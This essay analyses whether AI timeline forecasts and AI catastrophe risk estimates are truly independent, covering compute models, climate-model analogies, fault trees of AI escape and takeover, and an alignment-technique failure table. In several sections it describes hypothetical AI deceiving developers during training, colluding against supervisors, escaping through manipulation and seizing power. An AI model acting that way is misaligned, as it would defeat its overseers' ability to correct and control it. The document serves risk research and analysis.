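Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, fairly close to GATE's 2034. Since both models get their compute requirement in the same way, this agreement is hardly any evidence that the requirement is right. If advanced AI needs 100 times more compute than the models require, both dates are too early, by about 1.7 years if effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as in the earlier example, or 3.5 years if it grows 3.7-fold.

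The AI Futures model doesn't inherit that error, so its similar date is better evidence. But it relies on METR's time horizons, as do METR's own extrapolation and the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues. If METR's tasks make agents look more capable than they are in real work, all three forecasts are too early.

The models in this family share other assumptions. Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures model all rely on effective compute, even though the value of a better algorithm can depend on scale. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation of GATE. GATE also leaves out data, and the AI Futures model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. A serious data shortage would make both models' dates too early.

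A forecaster can avoid these assumptions by extrapolating something else, such as revenue. Leading AI companies had combined revenue of about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing about 4.1-fold a year. On that trend it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. This calculation contains no estimate of compute, but revenue has grown because models have improved, and they improved partly because developers used more compute.

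Broomell and Budescu show why experts who use different evidence may still not produce independent forecasts. In their model, experts form opinions by weighting several indicators, and the correlation between the indicators is central to how closely the experts agree. If one expert looks only at revenue and another only at benchmark scores, their forecasts are as correlated as revenue and benchmark scores are, apart from random noise.

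Suppose three forecasts all put the arrival of advanced AI in 2032, and each is typically off by six years. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, there is a 4% chance that it arrives after 2038. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the three forecasts are equivalent to only 1.25 independent ones, and the chance is 13%. With one forecast it would be 16%, so the other two add little. The 0.7 is invented, because nobody can measure the correlation until advanced AI arrives, and even then there will be only one outcome to estimate it from.

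### Is compute the right thing to forecast?

In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from the compute-centered approach. Kokotajlo thought advanced AI needed much less compute, put less weight on the comparison with the brain, and expected AI could learn long tasks mostly by training on short ones. Cotra expected more difficulty turning capable models into systems that work reliably. They disagreed about the inputs but used the same forecasting model, so their agreement on a date within 15 years is not independent evidence for that model.

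Erdil doubted the compute model and gave a 50% chance that in 30 years it would seem to have captured most of what mattered. Erdil would roughly agree with Cotra if the model was right, but expected a much longer wait if it was wrong, because no other path to advanced AI looked as clear. If the chance of success within 40 years is 85% when the model is right, an overall median of 40 years implies a chance of only about 15% when it is wrong. Erdil and Cotra therefore disagree mostly about whether the model captures most of what matters.

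Cotra replied that the compute approach is broad. It covers both building agents from language models and simulating evolution, which would take much more compute, and one of these could work if the other didn't. Cotra added that almost everyone who had come close to predicting when AI would get interesting had used compute. Kokotajlo had considered about half a dozen alternatives in 2020, including surveys of AI scientists and stock market prices, and found them worse than compute.

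Forecasters who took compute seriously do have a better record, and the rapid progress since 2023 fits the shorter estimates better than Erdil's 40 years. But that record largely reflects one idea that many people used, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence for each of them. The three also agreed that a big improvement in transfer learning, such as an AI that masters one kind of video game and then quickly learns another, would shorten all their timelines. If that happened and their dates moved closer together, the new agreement would reflect a single observation.

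### How many climate models are there?

Climate scientists have studied this problem for longer, and they have decades of observations to check their models against. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models with the climate of 1979–1999 on 35 quantities, such as rainfall, wind and air temperature. They calculated from the patterns of error that the 24 models were equivalent to only three or four independent ones. Even after they removed the error pattern the models shared, the effective number was between 7.5 and 9.

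Shared code was one possible cause of the similarity. Some research centers had contributed several versions of a model, and some models borrowed parts from others. But when Pennell and Reichler left out six of these near-duplicates, the effective number rose by less than 10%. Most of the similarity extended across all the models. In AI forecasting, using models from different organizations might remove just as little of the dependence. However, Kuma (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, describes the dependence caused by shared code as more pronounced in the latest generation of climate models.

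The figure of three or four effective models came from a different formula, which counts distinct patterns of error. If every pair of n models has the same correlation r, this formula gives n / [1 + (n − 1)r²]. A result of three or four for 24 models then implies a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, by Clemen and Winkler's formula, the average of all 24 would be about as precise as the average of two independent models.

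Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, argue that counting the effective number of independent models can still lead to overconfidence. The models' estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles range from 2.1 to 4.4°C. If the models were worth eight independent ones, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all eight miss on the same side would be 1 in 128. We could then be 99% confident that the range contains the truth, which Annan and Hargreaves find implausible given the limitations that all climate models share. The figure of eight comes from the calculation that first removes the models' common error. Leaving that error in gives three or four effective models, and the chance that they all miss on the same side is between 1 in 8 and 1 in 4.

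### When forecasts agree because they are right

Models can also be similar because they are all accurate, and Annan and Hargreaves object to methods that give such models less weight. The formula for the effective number avoids this mistake if it uses the correlation between errors rather than between forecasts. Suppose two people predict AI scores on many benchmarks. The true scores vary by about 20 points, and each person's errors are independent and typically 5 points. Their forecasts have a correlation of 0.94, but they still count as two independent forecasters.

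Sharing good data can improve a group's forecast while lowering the effective number of independent forecasts. If three forecasters use separate data and are each typically off by 10 years, their average is typically off by 5.8 years. If better shared data cuts each forecaster's typical error to 5 years but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.9, the average is off by only 4.8 years. The average is now barely more accurate than a single member's forecast, but it has improved because each member's forecast is much better than before. It would still be a mistake to treat the forecasters' agreement as confirmation of the data they share.

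If forecasters publish their data, readers can count the shared part once. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share data. If two analysts each have ten equally good observations, and eight are the same, together they have 12 observations rather than 20. Averaging their estimates is about as accurate as an estimate from 11 observations, because it gives the eight shared observations too much weight.

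One can test whether forecasters agree because they are right by checking their errors on questions that have already resolved. Timeline forecasts haven't resolved, but many of their inputs can be checked every year, including compute growth, algorithmic efficiency and benchmark scores. When compute grew and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected, anyone who had used the same inputs was too pessimistic about progress for the same reason.

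Another test is to replace a shared input with a different estimate and see which forecasts change. Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmark-based time horizons and those from OpenAI's internal tasks amounts to about five doublings. If the time horizon doubles every 3.5 to 7 months, a forecast that depends entirely on METR's trend would move one and a half to three years later, while the revenue extrapolation would still give 2031.

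## Are there many independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe?

In the 2018 book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kaj Sotala argues that AI could cause a catastrophe in many different ways. He is responding to critics of AI risk arguments, who often object that too many things must happen in a row for an AI to become superintelligent, escape from its developers and take over the world. Sotala replies that an AI might not need to be superintelligent if it is good enough at one crucial thing, such as designing biological weapons. It might not need to escape either, because its owners might put it in charge of a company to keep up with competitors.

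Sotala also counts disasters that fall short of an AI taking over the world. Earlier work mostly discussed a decisive strategic advantage, which lets an AI dominate the world completely. Sotala's summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, adds a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. In one example scenario, several AIs each expect another to become more capable, so they turn on humanity early, despite poor odds, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

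None of this requires the routes to be independent, and Sotala doesn't say they are. Sotala's earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways an AI could gain a decisive advantage, each potentially sufficient by itself. But Sotala stresses that they can contribute to one another, and gives no probabilities. Anyone who calculates a total probability from the list has to supply the individual probabilities and an assumption about how they depend on one another.

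### A fault tree of AI catastrophe

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree for one kind of AI disaster. Six conditions at the top must all hold: superintelligence is possible, humans create an AI that can improve itself, containment fails, humans fail to make its goals safe, the AI doesn't adopt safe goals on its own, and nothing deters it. Below these, the tree branches into alternatives. According to the EA Forum's page on conjunctive and disjunctive models, real disasters mix the two forms.

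Sotala's longer list of routes fits into a similar tree. An AI causes a global catastrophe if all four of these hold:

- Developers build AI capable enough to matter (every route needs this).
- The AI's goals conflict with human interests (every route needs this).
- It gains a dangerous advantage, in any of nine ways:
  - a rapid takeoff through a hardware overhang, a speed explosion or an intelligence explosion
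  - a collective takeoff, in which many AIs become powerful together
  - a crucial capability in biological warfare, cyberwarfare, social manipulation or something else
  - a gradual shift of power from people to AI
- It becomes free to act, in any of nine ways:
  - escape, through social manipulation or a technical weakness
  - release, for economic, criminal or ethical reasons, out of desperation, or because people trust its values or think it too weak to do harm
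  - control in practice while officially confined, because nobody dares to ignore its advice

In a hardware overhang, computers powerful enough to run huge numbers of AIs already exist when someone finds the right algorithm. In a speed explosion, AIs design ever faster machines to run on, and in an intelligence explosion they design ever smarter AIs.

The tree has 9 × 9 = 81 combinations of an advantage and a way of becoming free. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of events that is enough to cause the top event, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists finding such sets among the uses of a fault tree. Every minimal cut set in this tree contains the same two conditions. Social manipulation is also on both the list of advantages and the list of ways of becoming free. If there is a 30% chance that an AI is persuasive enough both to escape and to do enormous damage, the chance that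 it can do both through persuasion is 30%, not 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2022) estimated probabilities for conditions much like the shared ones. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best people at some important tasks. He gave a 65% chance that building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070. If that happens, he gave an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build them. If both conditions hold, he gave a 40% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use. The probability that all three conditions hold is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 20.8%.

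The next table borrows this 20.8% and adds an invented 10% chance that any given route leads to catastrophe. If every route needs the three conditions, each has a 48% chance once they hold (0.10 / 0.208):

| Number of routes | Catastrophe if routes are independent | Catastrophe if all need the shared conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 19.3% |
| 9 | 61.3% | 20.7% |
| 81 | 99.98% | 20.8% |

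The 81 combinations overlap and shouldn't be treated as independent, but the last row shows how far a long list can mislead. Whether the routes are independent also matters for choosing safety measures. Sotala concludes that blocking one route isn't enough and that people need to deal with all of them, which is true if they guard the routes one at a time. With nine routes and the shared conditions, closing one route lowers the total probability by about 0.05 percentage points, while halving the chance that safe systems are much harder to build halves the total, to 10.4%.

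Misuse is a partial exception. A terrorist's AI may do exactly what its user wants, so this route needs capable AI but not the third of Carlsmith's conditions. If misuse has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and depends only on the 65% condition, adding it to the nine routes raises the total from 20.7% to about 24%. That is a bigger increase than going from four routes to 81, because misuse doesn't need all the conditions that the other routes share.

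One safety measure can also affect many branches. In Barrett and Baum's tree, encouraging safety research influences 30 ways that attempts to make an AI's goals safe could fail. They draw a separate arrow to each because the effect may differ. These arrows are also potential coupling factors, since a mistaken theory that spread among researchers could leave many of the 30 failures unprevented.

Barrett and Baum didn't know whether catastrophe requires the safety measures taken before and during an AI's takeoff to both fail, or whether one failure is enough, so they labeled the gate "AND/OR?". If each set of measures fails half the time, independently, the probability at the gate is 25% for an AND gate and 75% for an OR gate. If the two sets always fail together, it is 50% for either gate.

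### Carlsmith's six conditions

Carlsmith's full argument adds three more conditions:

| Condition | Probability, given the earlier ones |
| --- | --- |
| Building the systems is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
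| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions are true, so multiplying the estimates doesn't require the conditions to be independent. But Carlsmith warns that people may struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier conditions are true, and so may treat the conditions as less correlated than they are. Carlsmith also calls the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six conditions. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

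Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that the method had pushed the number down. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he points out that people who try to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step about 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. The forecaster Nate Silver made this mistake in 2015, when he used six stages to put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%.

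Soares's remedy is to make the later probabilities more extreme. If the first one or two surprising steps come true, some underlying force has probably produced them and will probably produce the rest. For a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument, Soares's estimates were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-step version, Soares's quick estimates came to 69%. Soares took this 8-point gap as a sign of having fallen for the same fallacy, but it is small compared with the gap between 5% and 77%, so most of the disagreement must come from the individual estimates.

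Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism and was considering a higher figure for the fifth condition, because humanity may often lose control altogether in worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage. Raising that figure alone from 40% to 70% would increase the overall estimate from 5% to 9%.

However, Carlsmith didn't think that every list of steps has a common force behind it. If one exists, whoever makes the argument should name it and give it its own probability. Carlsmith's candidates were a fast takeoff, general incompetence in how society responds, and the possibility that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects catastrophe, is right about things in general. Carlsmith saw no obvious way for the difficulty of alignment to affect when advanced AI arrives. If Yudkowsky's being right connects the two, the connection is in the forecaster's beliefs, much like the state-of-knowledge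 correlation in nuclear risk studies.

Such a correlation can still account for most of the total risk estimate. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that Soares's 77% estimate is right, that possibility alone adds 7.7 percentage points to their total, more than Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%.

### When survival needs many things to go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares reversed the argument by listing about fifteen things that must go right for humanity to survive. For example, a leading organization must have enough time to make its AI safe, researchers must see every lethal problem far enough in advance, and managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Soares put the chance of ruin above 90%, not counting misuse.

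If any of fifteen failures would be fatal, as Soares forecasts, survival requires avoiding all of them. Soares acknowledges that this forecast is therefore open to a version of his own criticism of Carlsmith. He agrees that the failures are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, so survival is more likely than the product of the separate chances of avoiding each one. However many problems one lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that humanity turns out to be much more competent than Soares thinks.

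To see how this works, give each item an 80% chance of going right. In the column on the right, there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to get everything right. Otherwise each item goes right 78% of the time, which keeps its overall chance at 80%:

| Things that must go right | Survival if independent | Survival with shared competence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 3.5% | 12.1% |
| 30 | 0.12% | 10.0% |

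Doubling the list makes survival about 28 times less likely if the items are independent, but hardly changes the odds if they share a cause. The length of Soares's list is therefore only part of the case for a high chance of ruin. The rest depends on how likely humanity is to be competent about AI, which Soares judges mostly from the poor response to COVID-19.

Soares also concedes that the items aren't all strictly necessary, since very good technical solutions might make up for poor teamwork or poor global coordination. In a comment on the post, the user titotal objects that Soares leaves out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Failure on any item is fatal only if this premise is true. If it has a 60% chance of being true, these failures can't make ruin more than 60% likely, however long the list is. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replies that human intelligence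 is so limited that early systems probably would win.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues instead describe four layers of protection, which they call survival stories because any one of them would be enough for humanity to survive: a technical plateau (scientific barriers), a cultural plateau (a ban on research), alignment (harmless goals) and oversight (detecting and disabling dangerous systems).

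In their examples, each story's chance assumes that the earlier ones have failed, and the last column multiplies the four chances of failure:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
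| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Someone who gives each of the four stories a 5% to 25% chance should put the chance of destruction between 32% and 81%. Cappelen and colleagues give the lower end as 24%, which seems to be a mistake, since 0.75⁴ is about 32%.

They consider the strong optimist unreasonable and argue that the risk is at least 5%. Even if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight together would have to save it in 75% of the remaining cases to keep the risk down to 5%.

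Multiplying the estimates is valid only if each one takes the earlier failures into account, which is harder than it looks. The estimate for oversight has to assume that AI has become extremely powerful, that no ban has stopped it, and that its goals are dangerous. Those conditions suggest a world that is bad at controlling technology, where oversight is also more likely to fail.

Soares's competence factor shows how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, a ban, alignment and oversight each have an 80% chance of working, and if it isn't, each has a 20% chance. On its own, each has a 50% chance overall. But if a ban fails, alignment's chance drops to 32%, and if both fail, oversight's chance drops to 24%. If a technical plateau also has a 50% chance, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.76, or 13%, about double the 6.25%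 from using 50% for all four.

Three of the five rows in the table use the same number for every story. Someone who ignored the earlier failures would also produce rows like these, although repeating the number isn't a mistake. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four stories as "structurally independent" early in the paper, but later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. For example, a strategic conflict between people and AI would make both harder.

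Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight also depends on risks being independent from year to year. They want humanity to survive for thousands of years, and they argue that small risks add up over that time unless they are perfectly correlated. An independent 0.1% risk every year gives a 63% chance of destruction within a thousand years. If the risk instead depends on one unknown fact, whether an oversight method works, most of it may fall in the early years, and a method that has worked for a century deserves more trust in the next. That record would be less reassuring if new, more powerful systems arrived, as Cappelen and colleagues expect.

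### Has anyone listed all the stories?

Leonard Dung objects in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the four stories may not cover every way to survive. For example, many superhuman AIs might exist, some or all of them with dangerous goals, and each might prevent the others from taking control. Humanity would then survive without a plateau, alignment or ordinary oversight. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" wouldn't help much, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of.

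Dung concludes that listing survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, while arguments like Carlsmith's, which list what a catastrophe requires, give a lower bound. Dung recommends using both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

Carlsmith's original 5% passes this test against the moderate optimist's 6.25%. His later estimate of more than 10% by 2070 does not, even though Cappelen and colleagues allow thousands of years for a catastrophe. Some of the conflict could come from their different definitions. Carlsmith counts a permanent loss of human power, while Cappelen and colleagues exclude cases where AI governs but people keep much of their personal freedom.

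In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept a world of many AIs as a fifth story. They agree that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubt that the overestimate is large. They say that someone who lists the usual reasons a friend might skip a party will rarely miss the real one. But there is much less reason to think that their list of stories is nearly complete, because people have seen many friends skip parties and nobody has yet seen a civilization survive superintelligent AI.

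The fifth story in the reply also differs from Dung's, which allows all of the AIs to have dangerous goals. Cappelen and colleagues instead describe aligned AIs that hold the misaligned ones in check. Their version depends on alignment working at least some of the time, so it adds less protection if alignment has already failed.

Cappelen and colleagues also sketch a simple model in which many AIs are safer than one. If each AI has a 50% chance of being aligned, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving a single dominant AI. With many AIs, about half would be aligned, and these could bargain for about half of the world's resources, so humanity would survive. The model assumes that alignment succeeds or fails separately for each AI. If all the developers share a flawed training method, either every AI is aligned or none is, and humanity's chance of survival is 50% again. Cappelen and colleagues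 don't mention this weakness, though they list others, such as the possibility that the AIs fight instead of bargaining.

### Branches that exclude each other

A risk tree can also divide the future into branches that can't both happen. For example, one branch might cover danger from a single dominant AI, and another danger from several AIs with none dominant. Such branches aren't independent, even though each describes a separate story, unless at least one has no chance of happening. Learning that one has happened reduces the chance of the other to zero, while independence would require that chance to stay the same.

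When at most one of two scenarios can happen, their contributions to the risk of catastrophe can be added without correcting for dependence. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a single AI dominates, in which case the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and a 40% chance that several AIs share power, in which case it is 10%. The total risk is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 16%.

Shared causes still affect how sure one can be of that total. If alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, the two risks might be 36% and 18% in the hard case and 4% and 2% in the easy case. The average total is still 16%, but the actual risk is either 29% or 3%. People who build such trees may use "independence" to mean that they can change one branch's 20% without changing the other's 10%. In this example they shouldn't, because evidence that alignment is easy would lower both.

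Sotala's routes don't exclude each other, so adding their probabilities would count some futures twice. Dung suggests conditioning the probabilities before adding them. The chance that at least one of two routes leads to catastrophe is the chance that the first does, plus the chance that the second does and the first doesn't.

### Harms that make other harms more likely

Each route described so far could cause a catastrophe by itself, but some authors think that several smaller harms could do it together. Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which strike all at once, from accumulative ones, which build up slowly. In a complementary account, Adam Bales (2025) describes AI catastrophe as a polycrisis, in which several crises interact and worsen one another. Sotala describes one such interaction, in which a disaster short of extinction could disrupt institutions and make long-term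 planning harder, so that a second AI project goes even more badly wrong. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned AI might behave well for years and seize power only after other AIs have thrown society into disorder.

In these cases one harm changes the chance of the next, as in a cascade, whereas a shared cause affects both harms directly. The two can produce the same probabilities. Suppose AI-assisted cyberattacks have a 20% chance of crippling a government, and an AI project has a 40% chance of escaping control if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. The project then has a 16% chance of escaping overall, and the chance of both harms is 8%. A reckless race between AI companies that made both harms more likely could produce the same figures.

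But the value of better cybersecurity depends on which explanation is right. If the attacks make the escape more likely, stopping all of them also cuts the risk of an escape from 16% to 10%. If the race makes both more likely, stopping the attacks leaves the risk of an escape at 16%.

A list of sufficient causes misses accumulative risk altogether, because no single item on the list would be enough. In the next table, five harms could occur one after another, and a catastrophe needs at least three of them. Each has a 20% chance if none has happened before it:

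| Effect of each harm on the chance of every later one | At least one harm | Three or more harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67% | 5.8% |
| Raises it by 20 points | 67% | 24% |
| Lowers it by 5 points | 67% | 2.4% |

The chance of at least one harm is the same in every row, but the chance of a catastrophe varies by a factor of ten. If each route on a long list is enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, a shared cause makes the overall risk lower than you would expect from the length of the list. The risk can be higher than expected if each harm is survivable by itself but the harms contribute to one another.

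Kate Vredenburgh raised accumulative risks as a possible problem for the survival stories. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model can include these risks because it covers such a long period. They agree that accumulative risks are politically difficult, since no single year of AI development would obviously justify a ban. Each year also makes society more reliant on AI and a later ban harder to impose.

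The last row of the table represents a world that learns from its accidents. Carlsmith expects a vivid AI disaster to lead to international coordination and research bans, and cites the reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares thinks society squandered the warning from COVID-19 and would do the same after an AI disaster. Soares also thinks few AI systems will be dangerous enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone.

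A response to one danger can also increase another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of allowing only governments and trusted companies to access the most powerful models, which makes some dangers less likely but could also concentrate power. A society could therefore learn a lot from one kind of AI disaster and still become more exposed to another.

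## Do alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

Three leading AI companies describe their safety work as defense in depth, the use of several defenses so that harm requires all of them to fail. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists it as a core principle and cites aerospace and nuclear power as examples. OpenAI also reports that, after several incidents, it paused internal use of a model that works on long tasks and rebuilt the safety system around defense in depth. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied the term to planned safeguards against misuse, which had four main layers: access controls, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of past conversations, and rapid response to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). In 2025, Google DeepMind also used the term for safeguards against misuse.

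OpenAI writes that each safeguard has "unique strengths and gaps", but doesn't estimate how much the gaps overlap. Several of the safeguards train the same model to hold safety values, handle conflicting instructions, stay reliable under uncertainty and resist hostile inputs. The others, such as monitoring after release and information security, work outside the model.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

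Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far the weaknesses of alignment techniques overlap. They took seven techniques and asked which of seven conditions would be a failure mode for each, meaning that the technique would have a non-negligible chance of failing. They covered only techniques that work through training or design, so monitoring, testing and regulation are not in the analysis. The conditions are general enough to affect very different techniques:

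- Safety tax: safety costs so much money or performance that developers won't pay for it.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, models begin to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate against people who use some of them to supervise others.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general.
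- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalization: a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

In the published table, the entries are as follows ("yes" means that the condition is a failure mode):

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
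| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

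Dung and Mai filled in the table by reasoning about each technique, supported by published experiments where available. They call the result exploratory and highly uncertain.

In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This also makes the model more useful, so companies would pay for it anyway. The technique fails once people can't tell whether an answer is right. That would happen with very capable AI, and much sooner if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. A deceptive model could also behave well during training to keep its goals. Dung and Mai rule out collusion because the feedback comes from people. That entry in their table is debatable, because people rate only a sample of answers, and a second neural network learns to predict their ratings and scores the rest. If that network could collude with the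 model, the first three rows of the table would be identical.

Learning from AI feedback uses another AI to judge a model's answers, following written principles. The judge might collude with the model. Dung and Mai also know of no demonstration that the method works when the judge is much weaker than the model, so a sudden jump in capability could break it. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. Collin Burns and others at OpenAI found in 2023 that it did on some tasks. This method proceeds step by step from one generation of AI to the next, so a sudden jump could break it too.

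In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Mathematical results show that honesty can be a winning strategy under idealized assumptions, which is why Dung and Mai think debate could expose deception. But debate could fail if the debaters collude against the judge or the argument becomes too difficult for any human to follow. The cost of debate is unclear because, as far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has built it into a leading general-purpose model.

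Representation engineering looks for patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. It requires few resources, and Dung and Mai expect it to work at any level of capability. They worry that a model that was deceptive from early on could trick the method, and that training on internal patterns could teach a model to hide its deception better. The "no" under capability seems optimistic, because Dung and Mai say the method might fail if important behaviors have no stable internal representation, and a much more capable model may well use concepts that researchers have no labels for.

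The last two techniques depart further from current practice. Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. A system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone, but for the foreseeable future it would probably be much less capable than its competitors. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, trains an AI to do the whole task, and repeats the process. Having a person break down every task is very expensive.

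### Where the text and the table disagree

For iterated amplification, Dung and Mai's table has "no" under deception and collusion, but they write in the text that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. They later name debate and Scientist AI as the only two techniques that may escape early deception, which agrees with the text rather than the table. Their October 2025 preprint has the same mismatch. For Scientist AI, the table has "unclear" under extreme capability, but they conclude in the text that it is a failure mode, because even a chatbot without goals might manipulate people or help them do harm.

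If we use the text's entries, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two. Dung and Mai recommend iterated amplification and Scientist AI as the techniques with the fewest failure modes, but by this count, representation engineering would have fewer than iterated amplification.

The third disagreement affects another of their main recommendations, combining debate with representation engineering. In their discussion, they treat generalization as a problem only for debate, but according to both the table and their detailed reasoning, it is also a problem for representation engineering, so the two techniques still share a weakness.

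### What does a second technique add?

Suppose that one working technique is enough for safety. A single condition can then defeat a combination only if it is a failure mode of every technique in it. By the published table, and counting "unclear" as "no", that leaves:

| Techniques used together | Single conditions that could defeat them all |
| --- | --- |
| Human feedback alone | capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization |
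| Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training | the same five |
| Those three and debate | capability, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization |
| Those three and representation engineering | deception, generalization |
| Debate and representation engineering | generalization |
| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | none |

Human feedback has five failure modes. Adding AI feedback and weak-to-strong training removes none of them, while representation engineering removes three. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training may still be worth adding, for example if they make failure less likely under each condition, but the table contains no evidence that they do.

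Two conditions can also defeat a pair of techniques together when neither could do so alone. The right-hand column leaves out these combinations and lists only single conditions that can defeat both techniques (in fault-tree terms, minimal cut sets with one event). For example, representation engineering and Scientist AI have no failure mode in common, but the safety tax already keeps companies from building leading models as Scientist AIs. That leaves only representation engineering, which early deception could defeat.

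The conditions may also be related. Debate resists deception because each debater gains by exposing the other's lies. That incentive disappears if the debaters collude, and AIs that are already deceiving their developers seem more likely to collude than honest ones. So deception could cause representation engineering to fail directly and debate to fail by making collusion more likely, even though the table has "no" for debate under deception.

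### Why the table gives no probabilities

A "yes" in the table means only that the chance of failure isn't negligible, so it could stand for 2% or 90%. The table also doesn't say how likely each condition is. To estimate the risk, one would have to add up, over every combination c of conditions:

P(all techniques fail) = Σ P(c) × P(all techniques fail | c)

The second factor depends on each technique's failure rate and on how the techniques' failures are related under each condition.

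Some invented numbers show how much is missing. Leave out the safety tax, and suppose that a technique always fails under any of its failure modes and never otherwise. The conditions are independent, except in the last row:

| Chance of each condition | Human and AI feedback both fail | Debate and representation engineering both fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalization 30%, the others 2% each | 35.4% | 30.1% |
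| Generalization 2%, the others 10% each | 35.7% | 5.4% |
| The same, but deception makes collusion 60% likely | 35.7% | 8.9% |

In the first row, replacing a pair that shares five failure modes with a pair that shares one barely reduces the risk, because the remaining shared failure mode is by far the most likely of the five. In the second row, the same replacement cuts the risk by a factor of more than six. Most of the 5.4% comes from two conditions arising together, which would not be captured by counting shared failure modes.

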